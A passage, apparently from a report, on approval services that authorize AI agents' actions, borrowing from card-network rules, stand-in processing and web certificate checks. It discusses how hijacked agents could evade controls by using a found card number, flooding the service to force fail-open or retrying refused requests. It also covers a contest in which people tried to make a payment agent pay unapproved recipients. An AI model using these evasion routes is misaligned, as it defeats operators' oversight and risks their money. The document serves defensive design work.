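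Mastercard calls this line of products Agent Pay for Machines. It builds on x402, an open protocol that lets a buyer and seller agree to pay by card, stablecoin or another method. It also makes payments of a few cents practical. Roberts doesn't explain how Mastercard registers these agents, or who checks each purchase against the $400 budget. If each seller saw only its own sale, none of them could tell when the budget had run out, so whoever holds the money would have to check.

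### How much of this is in use

Many companies have partnered on agent payment protocols, but the published evidence shows few payments made with them. Supporting a protocol or commenting on it is a much smaller commitment than using it to take payments. More than 60 firms supported AP2 at launch, including American Express, PayPal and Etsy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Visa named 12 early partners that had given feedback on its Trusted Agent Protocol, including Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe.

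There is less evidence of live use. *Verifiable Intent*, a blog post by the agent payments company ATXP, reports that Mastercard and the bank Santander completed Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent in March 2026. Mastercard's virtual card for agents followed in September. Visa's shopping and payment product for agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce, was still being deployed at that point, by the company's account. Visa had also partnered with the blockchain company Alchemy on a virtual card for agents earlier in the year.

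Things may have sped up since. Roberts describes an "unprecedented shopping spree" by agents in October and attributes it to mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, told Roberts that the industry was "rapidly getting to something that will see real adoption", so he still placed real adoption in the future. In early November, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported a broad partnership between Mastercard and OpenAI.

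The networks quote figures for web traffic and projected spending, not for purchases that agents have made. Visa's launch announcement said that AI-driven traffic to US retail websites had risen by more than 4,700% in a year. The know-your-agent announcement cited a projection that agents will orchestrate $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer commerce by 2030. None of these announcements gives the number of purchases agents have made, their value, or how many issuers and merchants handle them in live use. Without those figures, nobody outside the networks can work out what share of card payments agents make.

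Shoppers also seem reluctant to use the autonomous mode, where signed limits matter most. In a survey commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying things for them. People may feel differently about groceries than about clothes. But Muse also asks for the user's final approval, so in much of what the press calls agent shopping, a person may still see the order before paying.

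### What could work for other actions

These systems all decide, or help somebody else decide, whether a payment may proceed, but none decides whether an agent may delete data, send a message or run code. For example, the accounts agent's change to a supplier's bank details would never reach a card network.

The agent registry is the easiest part to reuse. A database owner, like a shop, would benefit from knowing which company is responsible for an agent, and a signature on a web request works the same way whatever the request is for. The certification behind the registry is harder to reuse, because an agent that has passed tests of how it shops may still be bad at managing servers. Each field would need its own tests.

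Signed mandates could also be adapted to actions other than payments, which AP2's documents explicitly allow for. Anyone can define a new kind of limit by giving it a unique name, a data format and an exact method of evaluation. For example, a mandate might allow an agent to delete up to 500 customer records that have been inactive since 2019. The database would have to sign a list of the records it was about to delete, as the merchant signs the checkout.

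That works because fixed code can count records and compare dates, but it can't evaluate an instruction such as "don't delete anything we still need". Mastercard's format already has this problem with a product's colour and size, and many instructions about messages or code are vaguer than those details.

Some standards work has begun on authorizing agent actions in general. Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing payment specifications. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a separate group on authentication for agents. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, that group's work includes delegated authority for agents acting on users' behalf, which isn't limited to purchases.

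The check on each transaction is harder to apply outside payments, because it depends on the agent needing a payment credential. Under AP2, the agent starts without one, and the credential provider releases it only after the mandate passes. An agent that found the user's ordinary card number in a browser could bypass this step, and the issuer would then check the payment without the user's instructions. An agent that manages a database usually has standing access already. To get the same protection, the database's owner would have to revoke that access and accept only short-lived credentials from the approval service.

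Other parts depend on money. A spending cap limits the damage from a wrong approval, and measures it in the same unit for shoes, groceries and advertising. Leaked emails and faulty changes to a live server have no equivalent cap. Merchants also wait for approval, and issuers refuse bad payments, because they have money at stake.

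## How fast must the decision be, and which actions should need one?

Card networks keep checkout waits short by setting response deadlines for issuers and letting some small purchases go through without the issuer's approval. An approval service for AI agents would also need deadlines and exemptions, but with quite different limits, because one task can involve hundreds of decisions.

### Deadlines for issuers

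Visa's rules of April 2024 give an issuer 10 seconds to answer a request from a shop and 25 seconds for a cash machine. In Europe both limits are 5 seconds. If the issuer misses the deadline, the network or another processor answers in its place. In the US, issuers must also keep their average response time over a calendar month to 5 seconds or less.

The shop has to wait longer than the issuer is allowed to take. Outside Europe, it must wait at least 15 seconds before giving up on a request, and it must send a reversal if an approval arrives after it has given up. Agents would need a similar rule. If the enforcement point abandoned a payment request after 5 seconds and the agent asked again, the service could approve both requests, leaving two valid permits for one invoice. The enforcement point should therefore wait past the service's deadline and cancel any permit that arrives late.

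These limits are much longer than the network's own processing time. Mastercard's *Optimizing your Decision Intelligence score* advertises fraud-scoring decisions in under 125 milliseconds, and Mastercard says its cloud risk-scoring platform averages 100 to 120 milliseconds. Neither figure measures how long a shop might have to wait for the issuer.

Mastercard's June 2025 rules leave the deadlines to separate manuals but set penalties for issuers that fail too often. The failure rate is the share of transactions declined because the issuer was unavailable, malfunctioned or timed out. For cash machines and Maestro purchases, a rate above 2% for two consecutive months is substandard, and a second level starts above 3%. The issuer may have to pay $15,000 for a first violation, the same for a second within 12 months, and $20,000 for each further one. A full calendar year without violations resets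 the count.

A 2% failure rate would be far too high for agents. If each of the 200 calls in a task had an independent 2% chance of failing, only about 1.8% of tasks (0.98²⁰⁰) would finish without a failure. For 99% of them to do so, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000. Real failures tend to cluster, so a given failure rate would disrupt fewer tasks than this suggests. But agents would still need a much stricter standard than Mastercard's, whatever happens to an action after a timeout.

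### Purchases that skip the check

A floor limit is an amount below which a merchant may complete a sale without the issuer's approval. Visa's public rulebook omits the amounts. Until April 2024, merchants without a chip reader had to check cards used for such sales against a bulletin of cards to refuse.

Chip cards allow another shortcut, in which the issuer in effect makes the decision in advance and stores it on the card. Below a limit set in the terminal, the chip and the terminal can approve a purchase offline, without contacting the issuer. Under Mastercard's rules, if the terminal can't process such a purchase offline, it must send the request online, and if that fails too, the purchase is declined. When the charge for a purchase approved offline arrives later, the issuer must accept it.

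Issuers can accept this because each unchecked purchase risks only a small sum. An enforcement point could similarly hold a signed allowance of, say, 20 routine edits an hour and count them down locally. But it is harder to tell which agent actions are low-risk. Deleting 10,000 old log entries may do no harm, while changing a few digits of a supplier's bank details could send $48,000 to a thief.

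### How long an agent check takes

The best published timings are for fixed rules. *Before the Tool Call* timed 1,000 requests to its cloud service in each of four configurations. The median was 53 or 54 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took no more than 77. Checking the rules takes about 15 milliseconds of this, and the rest is spent looking up the agent's passport, signing the decision and handling the connection. These times exclude the network trip to and from the service. Running the check on the agent's own machine avoids that trip but took longer, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because it required starting a separate Python program.

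There is less evidence about checks by another AI model. The same paper lists 50 to 200 milliseconds per call for small screening models but did not measure these times. A larger model that reads the whole session before answering could easily take several seconds.

Neither *Before the Tool Call* nor Errico gives timings for human review. In the invented example of the supplier's new bank details, the finance manager took eight minutes, including a phone call. Errico warns that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, and that overloaded reviewers start approving actions without looking at them, or abandon oversight.

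The table shows how these delays would affect a task of 200 tool calls made one after another. It uses illustrative values of 50 milliseconds for fixed rules, 2 seconds for a model and eight minutes for a person.

| Checks | Added waiting time |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules on every call | 10 seconds |
| AI model on every call | 400 seconds |
| Fixed rules on every call, then a model on 5% of them | 30 seconds |
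| The same, plus one human review | 510 seconds |

Most operators would hardly notice 10 seconds, or even 30, in a task that long. *Before the Tool Call* estimates that running a tool typically takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds anyway. The 400 seconds would annoy somebody who was watching, but might not matter for a job that runs overnight.

One human review takes longer than a model check on every call. But an agent can often do other work while it waits, as the accounts agent did when it paid other suppliers while the disputed payment was on hold. The agent loses the full waiting time only if every later step depends on the answer. So a service could take minutes, or even days, over a few decisions, as long as it answered the rest almost immediately.

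### A million agents

If a million agents each took 10 actions a minute and needed approval for every one, they would send about 167,000 requests a second. Lobo (2025) writes in *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* that Visa analyses over 200 billion transactions a year, an average of about 6,300 a second. Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) gives a higher rate for the latest quarter, with 72 billion processed transactions, or about 9,200 a second. About 55,000 of these agents would send requests at that rate.

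Capacity has to cover peaks as well as the average. Morningstar's *Visa Inc* puts the capacity of Visa's systems at over 65,000 transactions a second, roughly seven times the recent average. The million agents would need more than twice that capacity even if their requests arrived evenly.

No single company would have to make all the decisions, so the job is easier than it looks. Lobo counts 14,500 financial institutions among Visa's partners, and each issuer decides only on its own customers' payments. Approval services could divide operators among themselves in the same way.

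A service that checks fixed rules could probably handle 167,000 requests a second. At 53 milliseconds each, about 8,800 would be in progress at any moment. *Before the Tool Call* reports tests with only about 1,000 at once and calls for separate tests at 10,000 a second. But checking a simple rule requires only the request, the mandate and the policy, so the service can add servers to handle more requests. Rules that depend on running totals are harder to spread across servers, because every server needs the current total.

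Model checks would take much more compute. If each check took 2 seconds, a service that sent every request to a model would have about 333,000 checks running at once. Sending only 5% of requests would cut that to about 17,000.

Human review hits a limit much sooner. If people reviewed 5% of the requests at two minutes each, a million reviewers would have to be working at any moment, one for every agent. Reviewing one request in 10,000 would take 2,000 reviewers. Most of them could be the operators' own staff, like the finance manager, but somebody would still have to pay for their time.

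Agents that retry refused requests add to the traffic. Visa lets a merchant retry most declined requests up to 15 times in 30 days, but forbids retries when the issuer's code means it will never approve. A service for agents would need similar rules, probably stricter ones, because a hijacked agent could keep varying a refused request until one version got through.

### Which actions should wait

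Slow review makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent is worth more than the review costs:

p × L × (1 − r) > c

Here p is the chance that the review catches a bad action that the faster checks would miss, L is the harm that action would do, r is the share of the harm that somebody could undo later, and c is the cost of the review, including the delay. If p is 1 in 10,000 and three minutes of a person's time cost $3, review is worthwhile when more than $30,000 would be lost for good. The $48,000 payment qualifies if the money can't be recovered, but not if the bank could get 90% of it back. A model check that cost one cent and was equally good at catching mistakes would be worthwhile above $100.

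The numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of p for most agent actions. The formula does show which facts about an action matter:

- **Reversibility** determines r. Restoring a deleted file from a backup undoes most of the harm, but nobody can make the recipients of a leaked client list forget it.
- **Size** is the amount of money, or the number of records or machines, that one action affects.
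- **Reach** covers harm outside the operator's own business and effects on later actions. The change of bank details is an example of the second kind.

An outside service matters most for assessing reach. An operator has less reason to count its customers' losses than its own, unless a contract or law makes it pay for them. Without an outside service, it would set L too low for actions that mainly endanger other people and send too few of those actions for review.

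Errico instead sorts actions by how much the service must know before it can decide. The service blocks *forbidden* actions, such as deleting a live database or sending data to a known malicious site, whatever the context. Other actions are normally allowed but become suspicious in context, such as emailing an outsider just after reading customers' personal data. Some are normally blocked but become reasonable in context, such as deleting database records when the user has asked the agent to "clean up my test data". The service should defer the last group, which includes changing passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance period.

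The two ways of sorting work best together, because a dangerous action isn't always hard to judge. A fixed rule can refuse to delete a live database in 50 milliseconds, with no need to consult anybody. Slow review is for actions that could do serious harm and might still be legitimate. One possible arrangement looks like this:

| Kind of action | Example | Check before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easily reversed, small and internal | Checking a calendar, drafting an email | None, but the service gets a record |
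| Routine, with limited harm | Paying a regular supplier within a set limit | Fixed rules or advance approval |
| Hard to reverse, or affecting outsiders | Emailing customers, changing a live server | Fixed rules, then an AI model |
| Hard to reverse and either large or far-reaching | Changing a supplier's bank details, erasing backups | Fixed rules, then a person |
| Forbidden | Deleting a live database | Fixed rules refuse it |

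The agent can't sort actions itself, because an attacker who fools it into making a payment could also get it to label the payment as routine. Fixed code at the enforcement point should sort them by the operation and its exact details. *Before the Tool Call* has 21 ready-made policies that separate, for example, reading a file from exporting data. Some tools are too general for this to work well. A tool that runs typed commands can list a folder or erase a disk, so commands that the code doesn't recognise should go to a slower check by default.

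An operator in a hurry would want as many actions as possible in the top row, so the outside service, or a rulebook that binds it, should set minimum standards for sorting actions into these groups. Visa's rules bar merchants, with some exceptions, from splitting one sale across several receipts. Size limits for agents would need a similar rule against splitting one action into several smaller ones.

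### Approving a batch in advance

A hotel's hold on a guest's card is one way to approve a limited amount of activity before it happens. The hotel's estimate must not include anything for possible damage or theft. At a US petrol pump, Visa's rules let the merchant get approval for up to $175 before the driver starts filling the tank. The merchant then reports the actual amount within two hours of the sale. An online shop that sends an order in several parcels may get one approval and claim the money in parts.

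The accounts agent could use the same idea for a monthly payment run. It would submit one list with the payee, account number and amount for each of the 180 payments, and the service would check each line and return a separate permit for it. Based on the timings in *Before the Tool Call*, 180 separate requests would take about 9.5 seconds. A single request might take about 2.7 seconds, since it would need only one passport lookup, one connection and one signature. More importantly, a manager could review the whole list at once, with new or unusual payees at the top.

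This works because the agent knows all the payments at the start. But an agent repairing a faulty server doesn't know its fifth step until it sees the result of the fourth. The service could instead approve a range of actions, such as restarting any of three named machines up to ten times in the next hour. That is riskier than approving a list, because a hijacked agent could use the whole allowance. The service should therefore set the limit by assuming the agent will do the worst the approval permits.

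If the operator withdraws the agent's authority halfway through a batch, the remaining actions will still go through unless the revocation reaches the enforcement point in time.

### What goes unseen

If low-risk actions skip the service, the service loses some of the information it needs to judge other actions. In Errico's example of the outside email, the warning sign is that the agent has just read customers' personal data. If reading counts as low-risk and the service has no record of it, the email looks ordinary.

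The enforcement point can fix much of this by sending a record of each unchecked action without delaying the action. The record might arrive too late, so the next request that needs approval should include any records the service hasn't yet received. But the million agents would still send 167,000 messages a second, and operators would still have to disclose their routine work to an outsider.

A kill switch would also take longer to work, because the agent could go on reading files until it tried something that needed approval. Some actions that look like reading can also leak data. A web search, for example, sends its search terms outside the company, and a hijacked agent could put a customer's details in them.

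The service could look for such mistakes by sending a random 1% of the low-risk actions to the slower model check. In a task of 200 calls, that would add at most about 4 seconds.

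## What should happen when the approving service cannot be reached?

An approval service will sometimes crash, lose its connection or receive more requests than it can handle. The enforcement point can then block the waiting action (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Card networks have a third option, stand-in processing.

### How a network stands in for an issuer

When an issuer doesn't answer a payment request in time, Mastercard passes the request to its stand-in service or to another provider that the issuer has named. The stand-in service checks the payment against preset limits and answers the shop, and the issuer gets a record of the decision afterwards. According to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* (2020), the practice is as old as Visa's processing network, takes milliseconds, and covers planned maintenance as well as breakdowns.

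The limits are usually tighter than normal. Paymentology's *STIP rules*, a guide from a company that processes payments for issuers, gives the example of a card with a normal limit of $5,000 per purchase and a stand-in limit of $1,000, so a $4,000 purchase that would normally go through would be declined during an outage. An issuer can also set limits by risk, such as $5,000 for its most trusted customers and $100 for its riskiest.

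Mastercard requires every issuer of its cards to use the stand-in service and to set limits at or above the network's defaults, which include a minimum for the daily total. Otherwise an issuer could set its limits to zero, and shops would lose sales whenever the issuer's computers failed. The issuer is liable for every transaction that the service authorizes, with or without a PIN check, even though Mastercard sets the minimum limits. A shop can therefore rely on a stand-in approval as much as on any other, and the issuer has a reason to keep its own systems running.

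Some security checks continue during an outage. Mastercard requires the stand-in service to verify the code that a chip card generates for each purchase, so a purchase made with a crude copy of the card should still be declined. If Mastercard detects fraud in a range of card numbers, it may, at its sole discretion, refuse some or all stand-in requests for that range. An authorization system for agents with a similar power could suspend stand-in approvals for every agent built on a product that attackers had learned to hijack.

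### A model that copies the issuer

Fixed limits turn away many good customers. Visa's *Smarter STIP*, the company's account of a machine-learning model it launched in October 2020, reports an approval rate of 67% when Visa stood in for issuers, compared with 93% when issuers answered for themselves. Visa counted 101 million transactions a year during outages. In February 2019, a large Canadian processor was offline for eight hours and all 600,000 transactions were declined. A month earlier, a three-hour outage at a Latin American bank led to 200,000 declines.

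Visa blamed rules that treated every account in a card range alike, whatever its history, and that issuers had set too cautiously. It trained its new model on six months of transactions, mostly from times when the issuers were working, so that the training data included their real decisions. The model uses the sequence of an account's past transactions to predict whether the issuer would approve the next one. Its predictions matched the issuer's decisions more than 95% of the time.

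That is less impressive than it sounds, because if issuers approve 93% of payments, a program that approved everything would match them 93% of the time. The share of issuers' refusals that the model also refused would be more useful, but Visa's account doesn't include it. Visa does report that during a later outage at a European bank, the model raised approvals by more than 30% for online and other remote purchases and by 20% for in-person purchases. Finextra's *Visa uses AI to reduce declined transactions during service outages* quotes a broader claim from the launch, that declines could fall by up to 50% in some cases. A later Visa product page still gives "up to 95% accuracy".

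Visa says this is not a fraud model. Most refusals come from things like low balances and activity limits, and only a small portion from suspected fraud, so a model can copy an issuer's decisions well without learning much about fraud. Even a perfect copy would approve a thief's purchase if the issuer would have approved it.

A copy of an approval service for agents would have the same weakness, probably in a worse form. Suppose one requested action in 100,000 is harmful and the service blocks every harmful one. A copy that approved all the harmful actions but was right about everything else would still match the service 99.999% of the time. The match rate therefore provides almost no information about how the copy handles the actions the service is meant to stop.

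### Designs for agents mostly fail closed

Errico forbids any fail-open mode that bypasses the policy check, and requires a deferred action to be denied if it times out. But the specification isn't quite consistent, because it describes the failure mode as "configurable" for checks that run inside the agent's own program, and only recommends that they fail closed. *Before the Tool Call* also denies by default when the service is unavailable, but it lets operators switch to failing open, with an entry in the audit log, during development or migration, and a company could stay in "migration" for years.

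*Faramesh* (2026), another design for controlling what agents execute, denies an action if the deciding component crashes or times out. If the network fails, it may keep the action waiting instead, but it never treats a missing response as approval.

At least one product, Oathpost, has the opposite default. Shaw (2026) tested this service, which decides on agents' tool calls, in *No Decision Without a Record*. When no decision arrives, Oathpost lets the call run by default and writes a "gap marker", a local record that the call ran without a decision. Its documentation recommends failing closed for any agent role that is supposed to enforce a policy. But if a company never changes the default, its agents will act without approval during an outage.

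Failing closed seems to work when a company turns it on. Shaw crashed the database, killed the decision service and crashed its memory store while sending 17,810 calls through the product's client library. When a role was set to enforce and fail closed, none of its calls ran without a recorded approval. All the tests ran on one laptop, so they are better evidence about the logic than about a large live service.

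Overload can also cause an outage. Each Oathpost server process accepts 64 decision requests at once and rejects any beyond that, and the client treats a rejection like any other failure to get a decision. A hijacked agent that could flood the service might therefore be allowed to act under the default setting. If the store that holds running totals is down, Oathpost still decides for roles with looser settings, but it treats the totals as zero and marks the affected rules as "not evaluated". A cap on hourly actions therefore stops working until the store is back.

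Failing closed can also do harm, most clearly with physical machines. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, blocks ordinary actions when its check is unavailable but approves a few emergency actions in advance, including stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. Software agents need something similar. An agent that can no longer get approvals halfway through moving a database could leave the data split between two machines, so it should at least be able to undo the move.

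### What happened to the web's live check

Web browsers ran a live check of this kind at enormous scale for years. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a certificate authority, which is a company or non-profit. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let a browser check with the authority that a certificate was still valid before trusting the site.

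Volume wasn't the main problem. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, handled about 340 billion of these requests a month at its peak, or more than 140,000 a second. That is close to the 167,000 a second that a million busy agents would send. But a content delivery network handled most of Let's Encrypt's requests, and only 15,000 a second reached its own servers. Stored copies can serve many visitors to a website because they need the same answer about its certificate, whereas a permit for one exact payment is no use to anyone else.

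When no answer arrived, browsers generally connected anyway, which their developers call soft-fail. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on the blog of Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explains why. Connections to the authorities sometimes failed for innocent reasons, and the login pages of hotel networks often blocked them. If browsers had refused to connect without an answer, anyone who took down an authority's OCSP service could also have made many websites unreachable.

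Soft-fail checks often gave no protection during an attack. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares them to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen key, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, and an attacker who can do that can often block the OCSP request too.

The 2014 post describes one case where soft-fail still helps. Someone who emails a victim a malicious program with a revoked signature may have no control over the victim's connection, so the check will usually get through. Failing open is tolerable against attackers who can't cause the outage. Whether a hijacked agent can cause one depends on where the enforcement point is. An agent that runs on the same machine as the check may be able to cut its connection, but would have much more difficulty cutting the connection between a bank and the approval service.

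A website could opt into a stricter version by getting a certificate marked "Must Staple", which required browsers to refuse the connection unless the site itself supplied a recent OCSP answer. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* says the feature never gained wide browser support, and that popular web servers handled the answers in ways that risked serious downtime. Helme's *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* says site owners also disliked making their availability depend on a responder they didn't control.

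Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Its main stated reason was privacy, because each request revealed to the certificate authority which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. Its second was the cost and complexity of running the service, and it did not give soft-fail as the reason. The privacy objection applies even more strongly to an approval service, which receives the details of each action.

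Browsers now rely more on lists they receive in advance. Chrome gets regular updates of selected revocations. Firefox stores a compressed list of all the revocations recorded in public certificate logs. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the browser refreshes this list every 12 hours and checks it without contacting anyone. Updating the list takes about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day. An attacker can still block the updates, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of the revocation, which is much harder than blocking one request during an attack.

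Only part of this carries over to agents. A bank could keep a list of agents whose authority has been withdrawn and refresh it every few minutes, so the kill switch would still mostly work during an outage. But nobody can send out a list of good and bad actions in advance, because most of them haven't been devised yet.

### When is it worth letting an action through?

A simple rule compares the expected costs of the two mistakes. Let the action through if

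p × L < (1 − p) × c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of blocking it if it is legitimate. The left side is the expected cost of allowing the action, and the right side is the expected cost of blocking it. If p is 1 in 100,000 and c is $5, the two sides are equal when L is 99,999 × $5, or about $500,000. With those numbers, the enforcement point should allow almost any payment an ordinary company makes.

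That seems far too generous, and the main reason is p. The break-even loss falls quickly as p rises:

| Chance that the action is harmful | Break-even loss if blocking costs $5 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About $500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About $5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $495 |

During an outage, p is likely to be higher, partly because the service is no longer removing harmful requests. If an operator estimates p from actions that the service approved, and the service normally catches 90% of harmful ones, the rate among unchecked requests is about ten times higher than that estimate.

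Attackers can also time their requests for outages. Suppose outages take up 0.1% of the time, 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, and attackers send half of the harmful ones during outages. Then p during an outage is 0.00001 × 0.5 / 0.001, or 1 in 200, and the break-even loss drops from $500,000 to $995. An attacker who can cause an outage doesn't have to wait for one. The numbers are invented, but attackers only need to know that the controls get weaker when the service is down to produce this effect.

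The cost of blocking is also different for agents, and usually lower. A shopper whose card fails may leave without the coat and never come back. An agent can queue its request and do something else, so c is often just the cost of a delay. But if the agent is repairing a hospital's appointment system, an hour's delay could cost far more than $5.

The rule is unreliable when nobody can set a reasonable upper limit on L. Average savings don't help an operator that a single loss has put out of business, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of erasing all of a company's records isn't acceptable just because the other 99,999 actions each save $5. Some losses also fall on people who gain nothing from the agent's speed, such as patients whose medical records are leaked. And the rule evaluates each action separately, although the same forged instruction could fool thousands of similar agents in one afternoon.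 For irreversible actions with very large or unknown losses, it seems better to wait for the service and accept the cost.

### A stand-in policy for agents

An agent system has no card network to respond on behalf of an unreachable approval service. The closest substitute is a stand-in policy that the service writes and signs in advance and stores at the enforcement point. The operator shouldn't write this policy, because it would then be approving its own actions whenever the service was down.

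The policy could sort actions roughly like this:

| Action | During an outage | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or drafting inside the company | Allow and record | The service gets the records |
| Small, routine action within the cached mandate | Allow up to a low total | The service reviews each one |
| Large, irreversible or outward-facing action | Hold in a queue | The service decides as usual |
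| Change to payees, permissions or the policy itself | Hold in a queue | The service decides as usual |
| Stopping, cancelling or undoing the agent's own unfinished work | Allow and alert a person | The service reviews it |

The second row depends on the enforcement point having a recent copy of the agent's mandate. Stored decisions would be less useful. *Faramesh* allows a decision to be reused only when the action, the policy and the state of the system are all the same, so last month's approval can't justify this month's payment. A stored mandate covers new actions but goes out of date, so it should expire after perhaps a day without contact.

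The caps have to apply to totals as well as single actions. A limit of $1,000 per payment and $5,000 in total would let the accounts agent pay a few couriers and utility bills. Mastercard's default totals are daily, but an agent's allowance should probably not reset until the service has returned and reviewed the payments. Otherwise an attacker who could keep the service offline for a week would get a new allowance each day. If the agent can pay through two banks, the $5,000 has to be divided between them.

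Card issuers choose these numbers carefully partly because they pay for the errors. If an approval service were similarly liable for everything its stand-in policy allowed, it would have to consider its total exposure across all customers. With 10,000 operators and a cap of $5,000 each, one long outage could expose it to $50 million in losses. The service would therefore want lower caps than operators would, and they could reasonably negotiate over them. Mastercard's minimum for stand-in limits has no obvious use here, at least until an outage at one operator regularly stops business at others.

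Changes to payees and permissions wait even when they move no money, because they affect what the service will later treat as normal. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for shared agent infrastructure, sets a similar rule. During an outage, its components may display old information if they mark it as old. But when they can't confirm critical evidence, they must reject or suspend both authorization changes and the checks that precede high-risk actions.

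An operator might also fake an outage. If disconnecting from the service switched its agents to looser rules, it could disconnect whenever the service withheld approval. This is another reason to have the bank, or whichever outside system carries out the action, decide when the service is unreachable. The service should also compare the outages that each operator's systems report with its own logs and investigate suspicious patterns, such as a connection that always fails just before the end of the quarter.

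### Putting the records back together

When the service returns, it needs a record of what happened while it was unreachable. The enforcement point should write this record to disk before it lets each stand-in action run, as Oathpost does with its gap markers. Shaw also describes Tracekit, which sets the failure mode separately for each class of tool. When the component that signs records is unreachable, calls in the closed class stop. Calls in the open class still run, and Tracekit adds a signed record of the gap later.

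These records can be misleading. In Shaw's main tests, with 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of fault, 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second deadline, and another 287 requests got no answer although the service had recorded a decision. An auditor who assumed that every recorded approval was a completed action would get some of them wrong. In separate tests of the client library, when the service was slow, 65 calls produced two records, one from a client that had given up waiting and one from the service. Every action therefore needs a unique number that stays the same across retries, so the service can match its decision with the bank's record of what was paid.

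A database crash can erase some records. Shaw ran a weakened version of the system that answered before its database had safely stored the decision. Database crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that clients had already received. The chain of hashes still passed its check each time, because losing the newest entries doesn't break any of the remaining links. A stand-in journal at the bank would give the service a second list to compare with its own.

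Finding a bad action after an outage only helps if someone can still undo it, so the service should first review payments that haven't settled and changes that are still pending. It should review harmless actions, such as calendar entries, last.

### The supplier payment during an outage

Suppose the approval service goes down just before 09:14, when the accounts agent asks to change the packaging supplier's bank details. The accounting system queues the request. A minute later the agent asks to pay the $48,000 invoice to the new account. The bank holds that too, because the payment is over the $1,000 limit and the company has never paid that account. The agent can still pay a $600 courier bill to an account the company has paid before.

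The invoice is due that day. If the supplier charges interest at 8% a year, one day's delay costs about $10.50. With a possible loss of $48,000, letting the payment through makes sense only if the chance of fraud is below about 1 in 4,600. The chance may be that low for an ordinary payment to a long-standing account, but it is almost certainly higher when the account details arrived by email that morning. In that case, the company should delay the payment and accept the $10.50 charge.

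If the outage continues, the finance manager can phone the supplier and then pay the invoice through the company's ordinary bank login. This doesn't need the service's approval because a person is making the payment. The manager should also cancel the agent's queued request. Otherwise, the service could approve it after coming back online, and the company would pay the supplier twice.

The decision is harder if the service issued the permit for the payment and crashed 30 seconds later. The bank can still verify the signature and check that nobody has used the permit, but it can't ask whether the service has since revoked it. Accepting the permit seems reasonable if the bank's list of revocations is only a minute or two old. If the list is older, the payment should join the queue.

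### If everyone depends on one service

Stand-in processing handles an issuer's failure only while the network itself is still running. An approval service used by thousands of operators would be more like the network than like an issuer, because a single failure could halt agents at all of them. Failing closed would also make the service an attractive target for anyone who wanted to cause that disruption, as Langley feared for OCSP. Errico leaves such attacks outside the specification and refers readers to standard defences such as spare capacity and backup systems.

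An operator could sign up with a second service as a backup. If each is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, and their failures are independent, both would be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year. In practice, the two might rent servers from the same cloud company, and an outage there could take down both.

A backup service also gives a hijacked agent a second chance at a refused payment, because the agent could try to knock the first service offline and send the same request to the backup. To guard against this, the first service would have to share each refusal with the backup immediately, or the backup would have to keep to the same low caps as any other stand-in.

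## Can the approving service tell a harmful action from a harmless one?

Fixed rules can stop an agent from paying anyone who isn't on an approved list, but they can't determine whether a payment to someone on the list is legitimate. The largest tests of approval rules mainly cover blocking payments to unlisted recipients, so readers can easily infer too much from the results.

### The APort Vault contest

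Between March and August 2026, the company APort ran a public contest with $6,500 in prizes. Contestants tried to persuade a payment agent at a simulated bank to send money to recipients its policy did not allow, and made 4,371 attempts in 1,128 sessions. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed these attempts against 14 models from 8 labs under two arrangements. One executed every transfer the model requested, while the other first checked each transfer against fixed rules, using the passport system described in *Before the Tool Call*.

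A run counted as a failure only if money reached a recipient the policy didn't permit. Uchibeke determined this from the record of completed transfers, so the result didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation.

The contest had five levels, and the middle three give the most useful comparison. In those levels, the policy named one to three approved recipients and capped each payment at between $500 and $2,500.

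| Middle three levels | No check | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to an unapproved recipient | **140** | **0** |

The totals differ because some runs are missing. Of the 68,970 cases run both with and without the rules, 105 ended in an unapproved payment without them and none did with them.

The 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 sessions at these levels, and one session produced 67 of them. Five of the 14 models had no failures without the rules. Uchibeke therefore treats each session as one observation, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate with the rules at 0.38% of sessions. Without the rules, about 3% of sessions had at least one failure.

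A zero is also expected, because a program that compares each recipient with a list will refuse any that aren't on it, unless somebody finds a bug or a way around the check. The test is good evidence that this program worked under pressure from people who stood to win money.

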